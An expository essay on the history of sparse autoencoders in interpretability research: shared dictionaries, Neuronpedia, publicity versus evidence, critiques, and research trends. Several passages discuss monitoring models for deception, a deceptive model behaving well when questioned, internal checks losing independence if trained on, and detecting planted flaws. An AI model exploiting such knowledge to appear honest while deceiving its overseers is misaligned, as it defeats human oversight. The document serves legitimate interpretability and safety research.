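A second penalty removed all features that fire on more than a tenth of tokens. The team also used a version of the Matryoshka method to reduce feature absorption. For the chat models, it took the original models' dictionaries and trained them further on Gemma's own answers to user prompts.

The collection includes tools for following a computation through several layers. Its transcoders come with and without an extra term:

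x′ = Df + b + Wx

where x is the MLP layer's input and W is a learned table of weights. The term Wx captures the part of the layer that behaves linearly, so that the features only have to explain the rest. A cross-layer transcoder goes further, with features that read from one layer and help rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. It needs a decoder for every such pair of layers, which makes 351 for a model with 26 layers. McDougall and colleagues trained these only for the two smallest models.

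By then the team was less interested in the autoencoders themselves. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the group said it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" but hoped the collection would be useful to others. The 2024 list of open problems had a section on improving autoencoders. The 2025 list dropped it and gave more space to practical uses, such as explaining odd model behaviour.

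### SAELens and Neuronpedia

Each group stored its dictionaries in its own format, which made them awkward to compare. SAE Lens, a Python library maintained by Bloom and Chanin, gives them a common interface. It grew out of the training code that Bloom had published with his GPT-2 dictionaries. Users can download a dictionary with a few lines of code by naming its release and layer. The library also trains new autoencoders and produces feature dashboards, pages that show a feature's strongest examples and the tokens it promotes. The dashboards use software by Callum McDougall that reproduces the ones Anthropic published in 2023.

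Neuronpedia can be used without writing code. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in the summer of 2023 as a reference for GPT-2 small's neurons, using data and code from OpenAI's work on automated descriptions. Lin (2025) recalled in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it soon became a game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players wrote more than 10,000 descriptions of neurons, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

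Lin thought the game was useful for only one narrow research question. In early 2024, with Bloom setting the direction, he closed it and rebuilt Neuronpedia for researchers working with sparse autoencoders. He had already uploaded part of Bloom's GPT-2 release. *Announcing Neuronpedia* (2024) reported more than 600,000 feature dashboards and a year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks from AI.

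A feature's page on Neuronpedia shows a machine-written description and the texts on which the feature fires most strongly. Visitors can type in a new sentence to see whether the feature fires on it, search for the features active on a given prompt, and steer a model and read the result. They don't need a graphics processor, since the models run on Neuronpedia's servers.

Lin released the site's code and data in March 2025. By then the site held over 60 million features and similar units from 11 models, with more than 50 million descriptions. The release let companies and universities run private copies for dictionaries they didn't want to publish.

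### Many studies of a few dictionaries

AxBench took both its concepts and its features from this shared material. Arad and colleagues then tested a new way of choosing among the same features, so any difference in results came from the choice and not from a new dictionary. Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement lists other work that used the first Gemma Scope, including studies of hallucination, of uncovering a model's secret knowledge, and of training safer models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 to examine how fine-tuning changes a model, a question on both of DeepMind's lists of open problems.

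Shared dictionaries also make claims easier to check. A researcher can cite feature 21474 in layer 9 of Bloom's set, and a reader can open its page and try to find sentences that contradict the proposed meaning. If the dictionary were private, the reader would have to train another, which might not contain the same feature. He and colleagues hoped that open collections would become a "common language" for the field.

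The same convenience concentrated research on a few models. GPT-2 small dates from 2019, but Neuronpedia lists at least five releases of dictionaries for it from 2024. SAEBench and AxBench both used Gemma 2 2B, as did steering experiments by Liu and colleagues as late as 2026. The available dictionaries also influenced which layers researchers studied. Arad and colleagues reported their Gemma 2 9B results at layers 20 and 31, two of the three layers where Gemma Scope has dictionaries for the chat version. The ARENA course, which trains people for AI safety research, also built exercises on Gemma Scope and planned to move them to its successor.

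Agreement between papers is weaker evidence when they use the same dictionaries, because a flaw in the dictionaries could affect all of their results. AxBench reported low steering scores for SAE features, and Arad and colleagues obtained higher scores by choosing features differently, but both used dictionaries that one team trained with one recipe on mostly English text. Llama Scope makes an independent check possible, because a different team trained it on a different model and different text, with a variant of TopK instead of JumpReLU.

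## What the results were said to promise

From October 2023 on, the public could read in company announcements, interviews and newspapers about uses for these dictionaries that the papers hadn't demonstrated, such as detecting when a model is lying or removing its knowledge of dangerous subjects.

The papers themselves were more guarded. Gao and colleagues wrote that sparse autoencoders had "great promise" for finding features and circuits, then immediately described how hard they are to train. Templeton and colleagues said they hadn't shown any feature to be useful for safety. But one of their summary statements was unhedged: "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". It leaves open how many of the features are interpretable.

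### October 2023

Anthropic wrote in the post accompanying the one-layer study that "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science". Chris Olah had said in February that the field's value for safety would depend on superposition. Eight months later, he wrote in a social media thread that superposition was "now primarily an engineering problem", one that mostly needed effort and computing power.

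Results from a one-layer model are weak support for such a change of mind, and the company presented the statement as a feeling rather than a finding.

The post also made a stronger factual claim than the paper, describing the features as "largely universal between different models", which meant that lessons from one model might apply to others. The paper's main evidence for universality was a comparison of two nearly identical transformers, and even there many features had no close match.

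On safety, Anthropic hoped the work would eventually let it monitor and steer models from the inside. It said that models are hard to certify as safe because we don't understand how networks work, but it didn't promise that this work would make certification possible.

Some researchers were unconvinced from the start. In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, held after the first dictionary-learning results, one participant said those results had made them more optimistic but still thought the field was very far from being useful, mainly because existing work failed to explain much of models' performance.

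### The announcements of May and June 2024

Anthropic announced the Sonnet dictionaries in a post called *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*. The company compared moving from the one-layer model to Sonnet with going from "a backyard bottle rocket to a Saturn-V", and called the result the first detailed look inside a modern production model.

The post contains most of the specific hopes that later writers repeated. Anthropic thought it might be possible to monitor AI systems for dangerous behaviour such as deceiving the user, to steer them away from bias, or to remove dangerous subject matter entirely. It also hoped to learn how its existing safety training changes a model and where that training leaves gaps. The features might also serve as a "test set for safety", a way of finding problems that remain after training has removed every visible sign of them.

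Anthropic cautioned at the end of the post that it had found a small subset of the model's concepts, didn't know how the model uses them, and still had to show that the safety-related features could improve safety. In the middle of the post, with fewer caveats, it concluded that the features are "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world, because clamping a feature changes Sonnet's behaviour. Clamping shows that a direction affects the output, but it is weaker evidence about what the model does with that direction when it isn't clamped.

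Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet*, an undated handout for the public, said researchers might in future change a model's behaviour "in a very precise way" by turning features up or down.

OpenAI was more reserved about its GPT-4 dictionary in June. It described the 16 million features as "oft-interpretable" and listed its limitations before its hopes. In the short term it wanted to use features for monitoring and steering, and planned to test this on its frontier models. It noted that engineers can assess a car's safety from the specifications of its parts, but that nobody can do this with a neural network. In the long term it hoped interpretability would allow similar reasoning about models and give "strong assurances about their behavior".

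### In the press

Reporters mostly repeated the caveats. In the TIME article *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work*, Perrigo (2024) included Anthropic's warning about the cost of finding every feature. He also quoted Olah, who said that with real understanding "we might be able to say when these models actually are safe", but that this would take a lot of progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Perrigo that the company was starting to make progress on something like an X-ray or an MRI scan of a model, which would let researchers look inside it instead of asking it questions.

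Roose (2024), in *Artificial intelligence black boxes just got a little less mysterious* in the New York Times, reported that the team had announced "what they called a major breakthrough". Anthropic's post had called it "a significant advance". The fuller reprint in the Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, includes Olah's warning that interpretability was still far from solved, his estimate that the largest models probably contain billions of features, and Roose's remark that nothing guarantees that companies would act on what they find. The shorter version in the Business Standard, another Indian newspaper, omits all three. It ends with a comment by Jacob Andreas, an MIT computer scientist, that the work was a hopeful sign, and adds a box of key points, including that AI firms could control their models more effectively.

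Andreas's comment changed further as others repeated it. He had read a summary of the research and said that understanding models would help people recognise problems and build better tools for control. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* cited him as hoping that companies "will soon have much more control over their creations", but his quoted words don't include "soon".

Headlines were often stronger than their articles. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) opens by reporting that the researchers had mapped "portions" of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts* describes the features as only "often" understandable. Tom's Guide's *Nobody knows how ChatGPT thinks* reports that many of OpenAI's features had no clear pattern.

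VentureBeat also confused the paper with Anthropic's publicity. It noted that this was very early research, but it quoted two sentences from the company's announcement, including the one about the first detailed look, and attributed them to the paper.

### Casper's predictions

The sharpest criticism came from Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, on the day of the Sonnet announcement. He had been asking for practical tests of interpretability tools since before the first papers on sparse autoencoders. In a May 2023 podcast (Filan, 2023), he discussed a benchmark he had helped develop that tests whether such tools can find "Trojan horses" hidden in a network.

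On 5 May 2024 Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper, each with a probability. He scored the paper on 21 May in *EIS XIII* (2024), adding 1 − p points for each thing it did that he had given probability p and subtracting p points for each thing it didn't do. The total equals the number of predicted things the paper did minus the number he expected. By his count it did three, against an expected 3.74, so the total was −0.74. Those three were the only ones he had thought more likely than not, but he was still disappointed.

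The three successes were the easier items, including people inspecting features by eye and a proof of concept for a useful type of task. The seven failures included removing a harmful behaviour in a way that was competitive with other methods. Casper thought the paper contained brilliant experiments, and he didn't consider the research misguided. But he complained that Anthropic kept presenting selected examples in the name of safety without comparing its method with alternatives on practical tasks. He was beginning to worry that the programme was better explained as "safety washing", or work that makes the company look safe, than as practical safety work.

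He also blamed the way Anthropic presented its research for a false claim in a policy document. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had told the UK parliament and President Biden, in letters about AI regulation, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. According to a commenter on Casper's post, the programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter to Biden, later said that he hadn't proofread it and that the claim was false.

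Several researchers rejected this part of the criticism. Cody Rushing pointed out that Anthropic's team had said clearly that interpretability was far from solved, and Neel Nanda thought the right conclusion was that a16z was lying to governments. Casper found these points basically fair, but still thought that statements like the unhedged one in the paper contributed to the misconception. Casper was already citing the false claim on the day the Sonnet paper came out, so that paper can't have caused it. If Anthropic's publicity played a part, it was the October 2023 publicity for a study of a one-layer model.

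Ryan Greenblatt made a milder version of the complaint, which I think holds up better than the charge of safety washing. He believed that others systematically overrated this team's work and that the team could do something about it. He thought overrating was especially bad in a field that aims to detect subtle and dangerous failures.

### Amodei's essay

In April 2025, Amodei expressed more ambitious hopes in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that interpretability was in a race with the growing abilities of AI systems, and that Anthropic's goal was for it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that, on the field's current course, he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He didn't explain how this differs from the 2027 goal, which already covers most of what he wanted from the MRI.

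The essay also discusses jailbreaks, which companies can currently discover only by trying them. Amodei thought that looking inside models might make it possible to block all of them systematically. He also developed the idea of using an internal check as a test set. A deceptive model would behave well when questioned, so good behaviour is poor evidence of honesty, but an internal check could be independent. It stays independent only if developers don't train on it, so he advised against optimising models on their features or circuits and against consulting the check too often during one training run.

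Amodei's description of the evidence was generous in places. He wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary was roughly that size, but only about 12 million of its features were live. Roose had reported roughly 10 million in 2024, and Olah wrote 13 million that July. Amodei did acknowledge that coverage was incomplete, and thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

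He also acknowledged a gap between finding features and making a model safer. His best example of practical use was an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. He thought it was too early to require such checks by law, since it wasn't clear what a law should ask companies to do.

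Reporters again broadened some of the claims. In March 2025, Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* suggested that the answers Olah was looking for might let companies ensure that AI systems "always follow human rules". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) instead contrasted the alarm in Amodei's essay with Anthropic's boasts about ever more powerful models.

### Which expectations could be tested

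| Expectation | Who and when | Caveat they attached |
|---|---|---|
| The next obstacle is engineering | Anthropic, October 2023 | Frontier models are "many times larger and substantially more complicated" |
| Monitoring a model for deception | Anthropic, May 2024 | It had yet to show that the features "can actually be used to improve safety" |
| Removing dangerous subject matter | Anthropic, May 2024 | "it might be possible" |
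| Finding a full set of features | Anthropic, May 2024 | The computation "would vastly exceed" that of training the model |
| Telling safe models from ones that only appear safe | Olah, quoted by Perrigo, May 2024 | "this would require a lot of progress" |
| Strong assurances about behaviour | OpenAI, June 2024 | "still early work with many limitations" |
| Precise changes to behaviour | Anthropic, undated | "In future, we might be able to" |
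| Detecting most model problems by 2027 | Amodei, April 2025 | "There's still a gap from abstract theory to practical value" |

Monitoring is easy to test in principle. Researchers could collect some conversations in which a model deceives someone and others in which it doesn't, then count how often a feature misses a case or raises a false alarm. The misses were the weak point in 2024. In a comment on Casper's post, Aaron Scher reported that some passages plainly about dangerous AI only weakly activated Sonnet's feature for that subject, so a monitor with a high threshold would have missed them. Scher had picked his example by hand.

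In July, Anthropic tried to properly measure how often features fail to fire when their concepts are present. It had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages for their relevance to each of four concepts, then checked whether the matching feature fired anywhere in the relevant ones. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to give a result. For the other three concepts, the team concluded that the features didn't perfectly match the loose concepts it had associated with them, and found some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic. If so, a monitor that tracks one feature per topic would miss part of the topic.

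Researchers can also test the removal of dangerous knowledge, by questioning the model before and after and checking that its other abilities remain. Clamping may not remove the knowledge "entirely", because it leaves in the model anything about the subject that the dictionary fails to capture.

The most developed argument was for steering. Zack Davis, another commenter on Casper's post, suggested that steering with features learned without labels could avoid some failures of fine-tuning on human feedback, the usual way of shaping a chatbot's behaviour. Casper answered that a fair test would choose a list of desired edits in advance, then compare features with the many other ways of making those edits. The Sonnet team had instead shown edits that its features happened to allow.

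Researchers could show that a dictionary lacked some of a model's concepts, but they could not confirm that it had them all, because nobody has the true list. Sonnet's largest dictionary, for example, lacked features for many London boroughs. In Anthropic's July notes, Olah wrote that Claude could answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in San Francisco, but the dictionary had features for only some of the city's neighbourhoods. He concluded that there were probably at least a hundred times more features than the team had found. He compared the rarest to dark matter and said they might stay out of reach for good without significant breakthroughs.

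Casper's list shows that people could state their expectations in a checkable form at the time. A small Manifold prediction market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, set a deadline of 26 May 2025 for achieving eight of the ten on a model about as good as Sonnet, and it resolved to "no".

It is much harder to say what would have refuted the October statement about engineering. In the same July notes, Olah reported very significant progress on superposition and then named five more hurdles to a mechanistic understanding of neural networks. Someone who believed the statement could call these hurdles new problems, and a sceptic could call them the science that was still missing. OpenAI set no threshold for its "strong assurances" either. Amodei's goal has a date, but "most model problems" can only be measured against a list of problems. Deliberately planted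 flaws provide such a list, and a detection rate on them would be a real result, but it would not show how often the same tools find flaws that nobody planted.

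## Why the method spread so quickly

Language-model researchers took up sparse autoencoders within months of the first papers, while researchers studying other kinds of network mostly took a year or more. The last column of the table shows the number of months since the Pythia preprint of September 2023. The last row is *InterPLM* (2024), which trained dictionaries on ESM-2, a model that learns from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text.

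| Date | Who | Model | Months since the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Anthropic | One-layer transformer | 1 |
| February 2024 | Joseph Bloom | GPT-2 small | 5 |
| April 2024 | Google DeepMind | Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B | 7 |
| May 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet | 8 |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 9 |
| October 2024 | Mostly Fudan University | Llama-3.1-8B | 13 |
| December 2024 | *InterPLM* | ESM-2 (proteins) | 15 |

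The method spread to biology mainly in 2025. *PairSAE* (2026) cites one earlier study of protein language models from 2024 and four from 2025, along with a 2025 study of a genomics model, though its list may be incomplete.

Research on audio models started early and then stalled. *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023), a study of a speech-recognition model, came out ten days before the Pythia preprint, and Lee Sharkey supervised both. A project hosted by Mozilla Builders later trained an autoencoder on the smallest Whisper model. But Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues still called the method "underexplored" for audio in *AudioSAE* (2026). By March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team could cite encouraging work on removing concepts from image generators.

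In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. By the end of that year, sparse autoencoders had become "a big focus" of the field, and Nanda (2024) assessed the evidence for them in *Sparse Autoencoders*, an invited talk at the NeurIPS conference.

### A known problem and a known remedy

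In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, from June 2025, Sharkey argues that the method spread quickly because the field had an unsolved puzzle, the polysemantic neuron. He borrows Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which researchers work within a shared framework until unsolved puzzles cause a crisis. By his account, researchers first identified polysemantic neurons in deep networks in 2016, and Olah stressed in 2018 how serious a difficulty they were, but the field made little concrete progress for several years. *Toy Models of Superposition* started the search for a practical solution in 2022, and computational neuroscience already had one in sparse coding.

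Sharkey has a stake in this account. He had moved to Goodfire by June 2025, according to *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025). He describes the flaws of sparse autoencoders as the next crisis and suggests that his team's new method, which splits up a model's parameters instead of its activations, might resolve it.

However, the timing does support him. Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a transformer in 2021, and hardly anyone followed. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that Facebook's AI researchers had "sadly" not continued this work. A similar technique spread quickly two years later, after *Toy Models* explained what it was for. But by 2023 researchers could also use GPT-4 to describe features, and a well-known AI company was promoting the method,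 so the comparison doesn't show that the diagnosis alone made the difference.

The diagnosis also increased the method's potential value. Cunningham and colleagues hoped their techniques would be a step towards "enumerative safety", their name for the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues had wanted. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Nanda's team, wrote that the best justification for the community's large investment was the hope that autoencoders would transform everything else researchers wanted from interpretability. Nanda similarly told Wiblin that the method had been worth a lot of effort in case it proved a game changer.

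The superposition hypothesis helped the method spread, and it also has some bearing on whether the method is right. If models do store features in superposition, it makes sense to look for a dictionary of directions, but an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty may still not find the directions the model uses.

### Features without labels

Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples, and it produces thousands of candidate concepts that people can look through. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda gives the example of three base64 features in Anthropic's one-layer model, which he wouldn't have expected in such a small network.

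Surprises like this are probably the best scientific reason for the early excitement. The protein results are similar. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), InterPLM found thousands of interpretable features corresponding to binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who helped create AxBench, thinks it is misleading to claim that the method discovers concepts without supervision. In June 2026, he wrote a comic song about the quarrel between supporters of autoencoders and supporters of his own methods, and annotated the lyrics in *Methodological disaster zone*. He points out that researchers fix a dictionary's size in advance, and that nobody has shown which of a model's concepts it will reliably find. Researchers also tend to adjust the settings until they see the features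 they expected, which he considers an informal kind of supervision.

Browsing can also make a dictionary look better than it is, because a reader who starts from a labelled feature sees text that fits the label. Smith and colleagues suggested instead typing an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia and looking at the features that activate. These features "do not seem to perfectly correspond to a crisp explanation".

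### Descriptions in bulk

OpenAI's procedure for describing neurons with GPT-4 was only four months old when the Pythia preprint came out. Nanda told Wiblin that turning a model's activations into concepts and automating the labelling "just seemed incredibly impactful, if it could work". Automated labelling has grown since. GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features of the dictionary used in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, including 2,984 for the sites where other molecules bind and 284 for repeats.

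OpenAI had designed the procedure for neurons, but autoencoders benefited from it because their features scored better than neurons did. Anthropic's test with shuffled weights had shown, however, that a high score doesn't prove that a feature belongs to the model. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, a good score shows that a text is enough to recognise the pattern again, which doesn't guarantee that the text is faithful.

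The procedure may also help explain why work on audio lagged behind work on text. Text examples can go straight into a language model's prompt, but *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes sound as "inherently dense" and usually in need of compression first. That study used a separate set of learned mappings to link its features to pitch, amplitude and timbre.

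### Cheap experiments

The remaining causes would have helped the method spread just as much if it had been mistaken. One is that training a dictionary on a small model took so little compute that a student could get a result without anyone's permission. The early dictionaries for Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small took at most a few hours each to train. *InterPLM* used a version of ESM-2 with only 8 million parameters and trained 20 dictionaries for each of six layers. Each run processed about a billion activations of 320 numbers each, and each dictionary had 10,240 features.

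The cost rises steeply on larger models. Potts estimates in *Methodological disaster zone* that retraining Gemma Scope would take about 175,000 hours on Google's chips, or between $210,000 and $350,000 at cloud prices, excluding the cost of generating and storing the activations. Nanda told Wiblin that autoencoders are "just quite expensive", but that researchers can train one once and then use it cheaply many times. From 2024 on, the open releases let most newcomers skip the training.

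The low compute requirement helps explain why many people could join, but not why they chose autoencoders. Linear probes need even less compute, and Potts thinks that in many respects thousands or even millions of tiny supervised models take fewer resources than one large autoencoder.

### A number to improve

Nanda told Wiblin that researchers used sparsity as a stand-in for interpretability, which he called a "very important and weird logical leap". They wanted interpretable concepts, but because nobody can define those precisely, they optimised for sparsity, which has a mathematical definition.

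This gave researchers problems of a manageable size. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* describes how shrinkage set off "a flurry of work" on remedies. Gated SAEs, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and the Matryoshka recipe all appeared between April and December 2024, and researchers could compare each with earlier recipes on the same axes. Several groups had already adopted the method before this competition between recipes began, so the competition explains the amount of later work better than it explains the early adoption.

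Researchers can keep working to improve a score even if it measures the wrong thing. Smith and colleagues later advised researchers to do much less "hill-climbing" on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

### Prominent laboratories

Potts writes in *Methodological disaster zone* that Golden Gate Claude led the whole field to commit to sparse autoencoders without clearly assessing the evidence or systematically studying alternatives. By his account, people treated interpretability and sparse autoencoders as the same thing from roughly 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025. In August 2024 he posted that the rapid convergence "seems premature to me". When he suggested other approaches to junior researchers, some were baffled.

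Golden Gate Claude may well have attracted many of the people who took up the method later, but it can't explain why Bloom and Google DeepMind did. Bloom had released his dictionaries three months before the demonstration, and Google DeepMind had published Gated SAEs the month before it.

Potts also says that negative evaluations carried little weight until influential insiders began to criticise the method. But Smith and colleagues, who were among those insiders, wrote that their own disappointing result wouldn't have been enough to change their plans, and that similar results from other groups, including AxBench, which Potts helped create, helped persuade them. Other researchers do seem to have waited for a prominent team to speak, since *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* calls Smith and colleagues' post the apparent turning point.

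The disagreement is partly about how to divide research effort. Nanda's defence is roughly that a method with a small chance of transforming a field can deserve a lot of effort before much evidence exists. Potts answers that the mathematical case was shaky too, so researchers should have spread their effort over several methods. I think Potts has the better argument about the field as a whole. A single team can reasonably gamble on one method, but Nanda's reasoning doesn't show that so many teams should have chosen the same one.

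### MATS and ARENA

The method had links from the start to MATS, a training programme in which newcomers to AI safety research work on a project under an experienced mentor. Nanda described the Pythia preprint to Wiblin as "a MATS paper", and the Whisper study came from the programme's summer 2023 cohort. Nanda takes on about eight trainees every six months, and some of them worked on the Matryoshka recipe.

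In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the interpretability researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso attributes a lot of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and to the number of excited young people Nanda was mentoring. Garriga-Alonso says he didn't follow the peak of the excitement as it happened, and he wrongly places Cunningham's team at Conjecture, so he isn't a close witness. But his view is consistent with the publication record, since Nanda co-authored the 2024 papers on BatchTopK and transcoders, as well as the work on Matryoshka SAEs.

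Mentors teach methods they already believe in, so MATS probably increased the influence of a few senior people's choices. Senior people could also turn researchers away from a method. Nanda told Wiblin that he had written the March 2025 post "slightly provocatively" to help move the field away from autoencoders. ARENA's influence is harder to see. Its exercises on Gemma Scope must have come after that tool's release at the end of July 2024, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all adopted the method by then. The exercises could prepare more people to use autoencoders but can't explain the early spread.

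Enthusiasm may also have delayed tough comparisons with other methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* acknowledges that the team "really wanted SAEs to win". Promising results misled them several times, and each time the advantage disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong competing method.

### Why the alternatives grew more slowly

Circuit analysis on neurons had produced some of the field's most admired results. Nanda had studied the weights of a small transformer that did modular addition, where totals wrap around as on a clock, and found that it had learned an algorithm based on Fourier transforms. But that network was trained for one simple mathematical task, and polysemantic neurons made this kind of analysis difficult in language models. Nanda told Wiblin that interpreting small algorithmic tasks no longer seems very productive to him. Researchers who wanted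 to trace circuits had good reason to try autoencoders, which might provide units with clearer meanings than neurons.

Linear probes are much older than mechanistic interpretability. Because they depend on labels, they couldn't provide a complete list of features, and they gave researchers little to browse. In one interview, Nanda said he had become "a big convert" to probes but called them "really simple, really boring."

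Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues published in 2023, also looks for directions in activation space. It starts from a guess about what the model computes. *Methodological disaster zone* illustrates the idea with arithmetic. Suppose a model correctly answers 2 × (3 + 5), and researchers suspect that one of its activations stores the sum in brackets. They also run the model on 3 × (2 + 1), and copy the suspected part of that activation into the first run. If they are right, the model should now answer 2 × 3 = 6. DAS learns which part to copy:

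new b = b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

Here b is the activation from the first run and s is the activation from the second. The rows of R are mutually perpendicular directions of length 1, which training adjusts until the model gives the expected answers after the swap. The swap doesn't change the part of b that is perpendicular to those directions.

A successful swap shows that changing those directions changes the answer as predicted, while an autoencoder's features need a separate test for this. But researchers must supply the hypothesis, a rule that gives the correct answer after each swap, and many matched pairs of examples. Potts concedes that preparing the pairs takes a lot of work and can bias the test towards the hypothesis. The result covers one question about one model, so it leaves other people much less to explore than a dictionary does.

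DAS also has scientific problems. Potts accepts that a powerful enough search can find apparent structure even in a random network, and he recommends testing whether the learned directions work on new cases. Some researchers have tried to combine the two approaches. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built dictionaries using known concepts relevant to a task, and used them as a standard for judging autoencoders trained without labels.

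## Where researchers, hiring and funding went

Christopher Potts complained that researchers converged on sparse autoencoders too early. Checking part of that claim requires comparing how many papers, jobs and dollars went into the method with how many went into the rest of mechanistic interpretability. Several people and organisations have published relevant figures, but few of the figures separate autoencoders from the wider field.

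### Papers

The best count of papers comes from Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing, and collected 199 records. After merging duplicates and dropping papers outside their scope, they had 138 studies. The table groups these by main topic.

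| Main topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary design | 1 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Methods for studying features | 0 | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Circuits and reasoning | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Safety and alignment | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Knowledge and retrieval | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Text analysis | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Linguistic structure | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Speech and multimodal models | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
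| Total | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66 |

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading the table as a growth curve. They dated each study by the version they cite, so a 2024 preprint that a conference published in 2025 counts for 2025. For example, they list the Pythia paper of September 2023 under 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-4 study of June 2024 under 2025. They also searched mainly for publications from 2024 onwards, and much of the early work appeared only on forums. The totals for 2023 and 2024 are therefore too low.

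The table is more useful for showing what people worked on. In 2024, half of the studies were about designing dictionaries or methods for studying features, so researchers were putting as much effort into the tool as into using it. By 2026 that share had fallen to 39%. The total rose by 13 between 2025 and 2026, but ten of those are studies of speech and of multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. Without such studies, the count rose from 52 to 55. By this measure, research on text models had roughly levelled off, though more than two months of 2026 remained.

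The share of the field's research that used autoencoders is harder to determine. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" returned three publications from 2022, nine from 2023 and 23 from 2024 in the Web of Science, an index of published research. The index misses most of the field's output, and its count draws on a different pool of papers from the count of 18 autoencoder studies in 2024, so dividing 18 by 23 to get a share of almost 80% would be misleading.

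In July 2024, ICML, a large machine-learning conference, hosted a one-day workshop on mechanistic interpretability that accepted 93 papers (ICML, 2024). The papers were non-archival, so researchers could still publish them elsewhere. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), the announcement, described it as the first academic workshop on the subject, so there is no 2023 edition to compare it with. A second workshop, at NeurIPS 2025, drew more than 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third.

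Sparse autoencoders were prominent at the 2024 workshop but did not dominate its programme. The call for papers listed six topics, including the study of superposition, for which sparse autoencoders were the example technique. The organisers wrote that they were "particularly excited" about work building on dictionary learning. Only one of the five prize-winning papers had dictionary learning in its title, and it received an honourable mention. The other four dealt with the geometry of concepts, reading information from activations, tests of circuits, and problems with counterfactual experiments. A few judges chose the winners, so the prizes are weak evidence about the other 88 papers. Submissions also closed eight days after the Sonnet paper came out, which left researchers little time to respond to it.

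### Jobs at the laboratories

In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that there were "perhaps 50" full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability. Its own interpretability team had 17 people, about a third of the total. The team had hired ten people during 2023, so unless several people had already left, more than half of its members had joined after *Toy Models of Superposition* came out. In October 2023, Anthropic had described the next obstacle as engineering rather than science, in an announcement that ended with job adverts. It expected the team to keep growing substantially through 2025.

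The estimate of 50 leaves out students and people on short fellowships. With so few salaried researchers, many of the authors at the July workshop were probably students, or academics who worked on other subjects too.

Anthropic's team wasn't devoted entirely to autoencoders either. According to its April notes, which don't give group sizes, it had three main groups, working on dictionary learning, attention and circuits. The groups were a little less separate than this suggests, because the circuits researchers were by then using dictionary features. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn were also setting up a smaller working group with the colleagues who train Anthropic's models, to look for model designs that are easier to interpret. This work was closer to the team's abandoned attempt to train models without superposition than to dictionary learning.

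Templeton and colleagues described scaling autoencoders as "a major priority" of Anthropic's team in the eight months between the one-layer study and the Sonnet paper. The Sonnet paper has 26 authors, but the team had 17 members a month earlier, so either it was growing very fast or people from other parts of Anthropic had joined the project. Author lists are therefore a poor guide to staff numbers. The ICLR listing for Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 dictionary, names nine authors, including the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, but they did not necessarily all work on autoencoders full time.

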